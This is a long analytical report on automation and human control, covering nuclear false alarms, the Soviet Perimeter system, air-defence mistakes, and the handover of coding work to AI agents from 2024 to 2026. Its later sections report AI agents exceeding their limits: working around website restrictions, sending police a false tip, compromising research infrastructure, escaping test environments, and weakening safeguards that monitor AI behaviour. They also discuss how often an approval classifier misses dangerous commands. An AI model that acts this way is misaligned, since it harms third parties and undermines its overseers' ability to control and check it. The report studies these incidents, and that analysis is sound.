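On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow got into the live system. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

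The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). American officials sent a reply that one of their colleagues considered insulting.

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski is about to call the president when Odom rings a third time to say other systems show nothing. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, placed this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the later date better, because a fault that night put 2s where there should have been zeros.

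That fault was in a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff couldn't see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed. At 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD said no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. Then the screen showed 2,020 missiles coming from the Soviet Union. At 2:37 a screen at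 the Pentagon showed 200 missiles coming from submarines.

Officers at all the command posts soon agreed that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers made no sense, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called the more senior conference, which led another airborne command post to take off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58, over half an hour after it had begun. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false warnings came back and the bomber crews started their engines again.

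Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the information and prevented anything irrevocable. But in 1985 Congress's auditor, GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Podvig also questions how much the people involved contributed. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, but they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers and kept following their checklists. He can't see why the incident lasted more than a few minutes. The controller at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, so a simple machine could have done almost as much at that step.

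Still, a machine wired to launch missiles at that point would have caused a disaster, while starting some bombers' engines was reversible. Both judgements can therefore be right. People prevented a catastrophe partly because their procedures let them take small steps while they worked out what was happening.

After the alarms, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told controllers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds that the Air Force built a separate site for testing software. The repairs cost more than $16 million. None of the repairs gave machines more authority to respond to an attack, whereas more automation followed the big blackouts.

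### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on the night of 26 September 1983, when relations with the United States were very bad. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then several more. Its screens flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the computer gave the warning its highest confidence level.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to tell his superiors whether to believe the alarm. His crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but they couldn't see any missiles in the satellite's pictures. He doubted the Americans would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly reported a false alarm. A commission found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in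 difficult lighting.

Podvig accepts that Petrov made the correct call but considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", though Petrov is often said to have saved the world. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed it too. In an emergency, the leadership might have sent the preliminary command, but Soviet procedure was then to launch nothing until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

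Podvig's evidence about Soviet procedures is more reliable than the popular story, which usually assumes that the Soviet Union planned to fire as soon as it received a warning. But we can't tell from the procedures what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, though he removed one possible cause of it.

The unreliability of Soviet equipment may have helped, because officers who had seen many false alarms were hard to fool. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent the country's missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one division's command centre, out of about thirty, obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. A system that rarely failed might have been more dangerous when it did, which would be consistent with the automation bias that psychologists measured in pilots.

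### Perimeter

A year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union tested Perimeter, the system that came closest to automating the launch decision. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual. Blair later learned from people who had designed and operated the system that the first missile had transmitted the order to launch the second.

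By Blair's account, it would have worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system by sending part of the launch codes to a protected radio station.
2. Equipment there checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a loss of contact with the General Staff.
3. If it finds both, the station sends a launch order to special rockets.
4. The rockets fly over the country for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order to missiles, which fire without any help from their crews.

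Perimeter thus fully automated transmission and largely automated assessment, but accounts differ on how far it automated the decision. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on interviews with former Soviet officers, describe a delay of about 15 minutes to an hour, after which the authority to launch passed to officers in a bunker. Other former officials said that the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand but never put it into service.

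Some of the confusion arises because people use the same name for both the network of command rockets, which certainly existed, and a fully automatic mode, in which the system would launch once the conditions were met, perhaps with nobody involved. Podvig found Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss switching on such a mode in a crisis and telling the enemy about it. They also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the Soviet system never operated that way.

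This is the best evidence that people stayed in control, because it dates from the time rather than from memories decades later. But Podvig himself says that nobody knows how much freedom the officers in the bunker had. If their orders were to launch whenever the equipment showed the conditions were met, they would have been in the loop but had little effective control. They would have had no way to ask whether the government was dead or the telephone lines were merely down.

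Perimeter stayed dormant in peacetime and would have activated only after the leadership sent the preliminary command. It reportedly entered service in 1985, and Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernising it. The commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty, but its present condition is secret.

The United States also had command rockets, from the 1960s until 1991, that could broadcast launch orders from the air. Someone first had to decide to use them, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains.

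### An American proposal

In August 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand". They expected hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles to leave the president too little time to respond to an attack. As one answer, they suggested an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack, choose among preset responses and direct the forces.

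This went further than Perimeter, which would have waited for nuclear explosions, because a system meant to make up for short warning times might have to act before any occurred.

The replies were mostly hostile. Luke O'Brien answered in the same magazine that the idea should stay dead. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the following month that he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

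American submarines also weaken the case for the proposal. An enemy can't reliably find the ones at sea, so the United States could retaliate hours or days after an attack. A strike on the leadership would still be a problem, since someone would have to survive to give the order, but a country can protect its chain of succession without automating the decision. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in 2024, and the government has not adopted it.

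### Which countries might automate more

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country's willingness to automate depends on how secure it feels. A government that is sure it could retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from responding faster, so it can wait and check. A government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first strike may accept a greater risk of accidents.

Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that would cross an ocean, partly because it worries that American missile defences could stop its other weapons. Chinese officials, according to research, worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and China has invested in AI that could help its forces recognise an attack quickly. By contrast, an American general responsible for bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear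 missions.

A country might also threaten automatic retaliation to frighten an opponent. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. Because the automation is in software, an opponent may not believe it exists, and the country would then run the full risk of an accident for little deterrence.

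The Soviet record only partly fits this argument. Fear of a strike on the leadership led to Perimeter, but the same leaders rejected its automatic mode. Insecurity seems to push countries to automate more of the launch chain, but not necessarily to give up the decision to launch. The argument is hard to test properly because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and so much about their systems is secret.

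### Promises to keep people in control

Since 2022, several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | What they said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | People will control all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons | Joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
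| October 2022 | United States | A person will stay in the loop for the same kinds of action | Review of nuclear policy |
| November 2024 | United States and China | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima |
| December 2024 | United States | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision | Policy statement in the defence law for fiscal year 2025 |
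| November 2026 | United States and China | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | American account of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi |

The promises differ in scope. The 2022 paper, which Russia didn't join, covers actions that inform the decision, and these should include judging whether an attack is real. The statement with China covers only the decision itself, so a country could leave that judgment to AI without breaking it. The American law is more durable than a policy review, which the next administration can replace, but it states a policy and sets no penalty.

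The 2026 agreement is the vaguest. Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's account of those talks included the phrase "always under human control" (quoted in the headline of Stan's 2026 report on the US-China AI dialogue). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

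Bessent's fuller remarks, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), rule out autonomy only for "major military actions". A nuclear launch would surely count, but it isn't clear what else would. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

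None of these promises includes a way to verify it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but software that waits for a person to authorise a launch can look almost the same as software that doesn't, and technicians could swap one for the other after the inspectors left. Governments also have good reason to keep rivals away from their command systems, since a rival who understood a system would know how to attack it. Observing from outside reveals little. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test of Perimeter without realising what had launched the second.

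Equipment might be easier to check than code. Two countries could agree, for example, that every launch circuit must contain a switch that only a person can close, and let inspectors look at the switches. They could also explain their procedures and crew training to each other. These measures would make cheating harder, but a hidden second circuit could still bypass the switch.

A country could also keep its promise while the human decision became a formality. In the early 1980s the KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn if the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that matched their leaders' fears. The program turned that information into numbers that looked objective, which made the leaders more afraid. The leaders kept all their formal power to decide, but the program influenced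 their beliefs about the situation they faced.

Podvig imagines the June 1980 alarm with an AI system's assessment on the screen instead of a row of digits. Officers could still call NORAD, but that might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

### Where armed forces let machines fire

Armed forces have been much more willing to automate the decision to fire in air defence. In 1980 the US Navy began using Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds incoming missiles, chooses which to shoot at, fires and corrects its aim. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second will hit a ship 20 seconds after appearing on radar 6 kilometres away. A sailor asked to approve each shot could easily use up most of that time.

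Phalanx makes mistakes too. In 1996, a Phalanx gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived, and navies kept using the guns.

Short warning is an argument for automating both missile defence and nuclear retaliation, but the two differ in most other ways. A navy can test Phalanx against drones as often as it likes. A wrong shot may kill a few people, while a failure to shoot may sink a ship with hundreds aboard. The captain also gives up very little power, because the crew chooses when to switch the gun to automatic and can turn it off when friendly aircraft are near.

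Patriot, an American land-based system, shoots at aircraft and missiles from much further away. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it and fired. A British inquiry also blamed the battery's poor communications and a probable failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

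Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and colleagues write that people had the final say over firing in both cases, but Scharre's own book, *Army of None* (2018), says the second battery was set to fire automatically. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", so whether a battery fired automatically or waited for a person's approval may have mattered less than it seems.

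Patriot crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by the United States and its allies during the invasion and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the computer had mistaken just one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms in addition to the nine real attacks, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time.

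The army kept Patriot's automatic mode because a crew facing dozens of missiles at once couldn't approve every shot. It began training operators on scenarios like those of 2003 to teach them when to doubt the computer.

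## AI agents in software development, 2024 to 2026

A programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of minor actions a day, whereas missile crews guard a small number of grave decisions. Since 2024, more and more programmers have stopped approving these actions. This handover is still under way, so any measurement of it is provisional.

### From suggesting a line to directing other agents

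GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in 2022, suggests the next line or block of code as a programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it. An agent can do more because developers connect its model to tools that read files, edit them and run commands. If a programmer asks it to fix an online shop's checkout page, it might find the relevant file, change a few lines, run the tests, read any error messages and try again.

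| Way of working | What the machine does | What a person approves | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting code | Proposes the next line or block | Each piece of code | 4 |
| Editing with approval | Searches the project, changes files and runs commands | Each change and command | 5 |
| Running unattended | Works for minutes or hours, testing and correcting its own work | The task, sometimes a plan, and the finished change | 7 |
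| Directing other agents | Divides a task among several agents and combines their work | The overall goal and the combined result | 7 or 8 |

Delegation, as defined earlier, begins when an agent runs unattended. The agent usually submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that a colleague can read before adding it to the main program. A person can therefore still decide what goes into the product without approving anything during the run, provided that somebody reads the pull request properly.

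The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the jump in what agents could do to November 2025, when new models from OpenAI and Anthropic let agents handle many harder coding problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic timed each "turn", which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then got somewhat shorter.

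The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were gradually learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people allowed them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. If an agent takes 40 minutes to finish a job that would take a person five hours, the short run doesn't show that the user limited its autonomy.

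As users gained experience, they moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user can watch closely whether the work is going well and still miss a dangerous command. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than average from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

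Anthropic studied nearly a million individual actions outside Claude Code, taken by agents that its customers had built. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where step-by-step approval takes the most effort. Only 0.8% of all the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and often couldn't distinguish real ones from simulated ones.

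### Replacing approval with an automatic check

Claude Code originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Many users had switched permission checks off altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started that way.

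On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approval.

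Anthropic had tested the change on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
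| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having them review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added little, since they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

This is large and direct evidence of control in name but not in practice. But the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers protecting a real company's database might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because users at businesses that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests.

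Like a chemical plant's safety system, the classifier can only stop actions, but it is less independent of the agent it checks, because both are AI models and may share blind spots. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

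People seem to supervise plans better than single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge, and rejecting it early saves work. This evidence suggests that programmers have kept considerable effective control over goals, but their control over individual actions has become a formality.

### Measuring completeness at the AI laboratories

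The companies that build agents are also among their heaviest users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents' total running time in the company's research organisation overtook human working time only in June. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

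OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users.

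Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to describe a much less complete handover to AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

| Measurement | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 45 minutes | January 2026 | Running time before the agent stopped, in the longest one turn in a thousand |
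| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | August 2026 | Total running time of all agents |
| OpenAI: 46% | October 2026 | Tasks of two to four hours that researchers gave to agents and agents finished without help |
| Google DeepMind: about 88% | October 2026 | Code changes in which a person took part |

The last two figures could both be true of the same team. Suppose its members give agents 100 tasks of two to four hours, each resulting in one code change. The agents finish 46 alone, and people help with the other 54. People write or guide another 283 changes, so they take part in 337 of the 383 changes, or 88%.

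OpenAI's percentage excludes tasks that researchers chose not to delegate, so it can rise either because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them. OpenAI warns that its figures don't separate these causes. Google's percentage covers a wider range of work but doesn't distinguish a one-sentence correction from an afternoon of rewriting.

The adoption lag is short by any of these measures. The start-up Cognition introduced Devin, one of the first commercial coding agents, in March 2024. If Devin counts as the first working system, AI was writing most of Google's production code less than three years later, though some of that code came from simple suggestions. AT&T took more than a decade after introducing its first dial telephones to convert half of its network to dial. Devin failed at most realistic tasks, however, and the lag would be even shorter if measured from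 the agents of late 2025. Nobody has comparable figures for ordinary companies.

### AI research done by AI

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system needs plenty of supervision. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

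OpenAI writes that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of the text its agents produce. That small share is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a one-line recommendation can redirect a month's work.

It is harder to tell whether all this speeds up AI development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents had automated some parts of it. The next month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. Agents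 already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

A standard formula from computing shows how the two statements might fit together. If agents make a share p of the work k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding takes 20% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project goes 1 / (0.8 + 0.02) ≈ 1.22 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only bring this to 1.25, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. A manager could reasonably call a 22% gain major, but an analyst might struggle to separate it from the effect of buying more chips. Companies also have reasons to sound more modest in a safety report than in an interview.

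### Taking authority back

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in one July test, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

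Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This counts as a reversal because the agents lost their authority to act on real websites during those tests.

OpenAI had made a more expensive reversal that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that provided isolated workspaces for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

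Companies do, then, sometimes take control back from AI. Both reversals were relatively easy, however, because each company owned the agents and could act without anyone else's permission. Anthropic can test agents on imitation websites, and OpenAI could use its computers for other work. When OpenAI further restricted its new Astra model in August, the computing power used for the affected kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

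Withdrawing agents from daily work would be more disruptive. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents, EconoTimes reports. Human help is also becoming less available. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. This is an early, mild form of the dependence that the delegation premise predicts.

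Meanwhile, agents were still gaining authority elsewhere. On 22 October, less than two weeks after its disclosure, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, not just the coding tool. The two decisions are compatible, since the classifier should block many actions of the kind Anthropic had disclosed. Like the response to the Flash Crash, they combined limits with more automation.

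Governments may force further changes. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

### Why software is easy to hand over

Several features of software development make delegation unusually safe and cheap. Programmers write automatic tests, such as one that checks whether two £10 books in a basket come to £20, and an agent can run hundreds of them in minutes. Version history preserves earlier states of the code, so a programmer can undo a bad change. A failed attempt usually uses little computing time. Most countries don't require a licence to write code. A company can also introduce a new way of working through a software update, whereas AT&T had to rebuild its exchanges city by city.

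Rapid delegation in software is weak evidence that hospitals or power grids will move as fast. A hospital can't restore a patient to an earlier state after a wrong dose, and the harm may take weeks to appear. A grid dispatcher can't try twenty ways of rerouting power and keep the one that works. Doctors also need licences, and dispatchers need certification. In Anthropic's early 2026 sample, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting actions exaggerates the difference because long coding jobs involve many of them, but the concentration is still striking.

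However, software and critical functions are far from fully separate. Software stalled FirstEnergy's alarms, sent Knight Capital's runaway orders and pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX. An agent that edits such a program can affect a critical function even if the grid company or airline never decided to let AI run anything. Strict testing reduces this danger in aviation, but tests only cover situations that someone anticipated. Restoring an earlier version of the code also doesn't recover losses like Knight's.

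Agents also write code that trains and monitors later AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers from accelerating AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The next month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Engineers can restore a safeguard from version history once they notice the change, but they would still have to recheck whatever the agents had done while it was weakened.

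## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some of these handovers took a few years, and others took more than half a century. No country is known to have automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Question marks show uncertain dates.

| Function | First working system | Machines did most of the execution by | What people kept | Response to a major failure | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
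| Telephone switching | 1889 | 1930s | Choosing whom to call; at first, long-distance calls and enquiries | Software fault, 1990: engineers corrected the program | None |
| Lifts | 1890s | 1960s? | Choosing the floor; a stop button | No single accident stands out | None known |
| Unattended metro trains | 1981 | Not yet: 11% of network length in 2023 | Timetables; the control room | Yokohama, 2019: engineers modified the equipment | Drivers returned for about three months |
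| Share trading | 1976 (delivering orders), 1977 (matching them) | 1999? (delivering), 2007 (matching, in New York) | Many investment choices; limits on risk | Flash Crash, 2010: price bands and automatic order checks | None |
| Grid protection | Early 1900s | From the start? | Settings; emergency power cuts; restarting the grid | Blackout, 2003: binding rules, new relay settings, more automatic protection | None for relays; Ukrainian crews switched breakers by hand after the 2015 cyberattack |
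| Reactor shutdown | 1942 | From the start | Starting up; choosing the power level; shutting down by hand | Three Mile Island, 1979: limits on overriding safety systems | None |
| Flying airliners | 1914 | 1950s? | Choosing the route; most landings; handling surprises | 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19: weaker software, more training | None for airliners; the FAA ended single-pilot exemptions for some small jets in 2026 |
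| Nuclear launch decision | None known in service | Never, as far as outsiders know | The decision | False alarms, 1979–80: clearer displays, separate software testing | Nothing to reverse |
| Coding agents | 2024 | 2026? (at some AI companies) | Goals, plans and final review | Unintended actions on real websites, 2026: Anthropic cut off live internet access in its evaluations | Yes, in evaluations; OpenAI also paused some training |

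The adoption lag depends heavily on the starting date. Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates full automatic control of lifts to 1962, about seventy years after the first push-button lifts but only about a dozen years after self-service lifts reached large office buildings.

Relays and reactor shutdown had almost no lag, partly because companies had nobody to replace and few routines to change.

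### Six explanations of speed and completeness

Nine functions are too few to distinguish statistically among six explanations, and anyone who knows how the cases turned out can make most explanations fit. Testing each explanation against the case it fits worst is more informative.

When events move faster than people can react, people have to hand the response to a machine only if they cannot arrange for it to wait. Relays are automatic because their response cannot wait. With nuclear launch, governments kept the decision and gained time in other ways, such as submarines and airborne command posts.

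The speed a task requires is also a poor guide to when it will be automated. Spanish dispatchers were still connecting shunt reactors by hand in 2025, probably because Europe had never had a blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Competition and cost explain well why share trading was automated, since an exchange that kept its specialists would have lost business. Airlines also compete, but their jets still have two pilots. The rules requiring two pilots apply to every airline, so none can cut its crews first and force its rivals to follow. The saving per passenger is also small. If a pilot costs $200 an hour and the flight carries 160 passengers, removing one pilot saves $1.25 per passenger per hour. Removing the second pilot only during the cruise would save less.

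Metros have a similar problem, since each driver carries hundreds of people. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), reports 2,279 kilometres of driverless lines at the end of 2023, up 75% in three years. That is an increase of about 980 kilometres, while the world's metros grew by about 3,160 in total. Even if all the extra driverless length was newly built, more than two-thirds of the growth was on lines that still had staff on the trains, so the difficulty of converting old lines can't be the whole reason driverless trains have spread slowly.

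The cost of automating a task also depends on how closely it is tied to other work. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast washing machines, which automated a largely self-contained task, with barcode scanners, which shops adopted in the 1970s. To get the full benefit of scanners, shops also needed new computer systems, stock-control software, trained staff and suppliers who would change their packaging. Telephone switching resembled scanners in this respect, while coding agents are closer to washing machines because they use files, tests and version histories that programmers already had.

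Having a safe state, such as a stopped train, helps explain when the last operator can leave, although trains on London's Victoria line have one and still carry operators. Automation in general doesn't require a safe state. A power grid has none, yet its relays and governors act without human approval, and an autopilot handles most of a flight even though the plane can't stop in midair.

Delegation is easier when errors can be reversed. A programmer can undo a bad change and an exchange can cancel trades, but nobody can recall a missile. Air defence fits this explanation worst. Phalanx and Patriot have both shot down friendly aircraft, but armed forces kept their automatic modes because failing to fire can also kill people.

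A better version of the explanation compares the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a late one. Suppose that an alarm is genuine with probability p. Waiting for a person's approval adds d to the chance of failing in a genuine emergency, at a cost of M. It also prevents a share r of the machine's wrong actions, each of which costs F. Acting without approval then does less harm on average if

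p·d·M > (1 − p)·r·F

Suppose an unnecessary reactor shutdown costs $1 million and a ruined core costs $2 billion. Suppose also that only one alarm in 100 is genuine, that waiting for operators to decide adds 0.1 to the chance of a ruined core when the alarm is genuine, and that operators would catch 90% of false alarms. Waiting then adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.1 × $2 billion, or $2 million, per alarm, and saves 0.99 × 0.9 × $1 million, or about $0.9 million, in unnecessary shutdowns. Automatic shutdown is therefore the better choice even though 99 alarms in 100 are false.

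For nuclear launch, F is a nuclear war, no alarm has yet been genuine, and submarines that can retaliate later keep d small, so the inequality strongly favours waiting. This comparison fits more of the emergency functions than any other explanation does, but it explains little about why owners automated lifts or telephone exchanges.

Frequent use lets engineers measure how reliable a machine is. Two-person jet crews had a long record by the time the American pilots' union accepted them, whereas nobody can collect a record of surprise nuclear attacks. OpenAI's researchers give coding agents long tasks even though the agents usually fail to finish them unaided, and a poor record like this is tolerable if failures do little harm. Even a good record may not be enough for people to delegate a task, since pilots still make nearly all landings by hand.

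The need for a record can also become circular. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, discusses a form of geoengineering that would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition has prevented even the small experiments that might show this. Airlines face a milder version of the problem, because they can't build a record of single-pilot jet flights while the rules forbid such flights.

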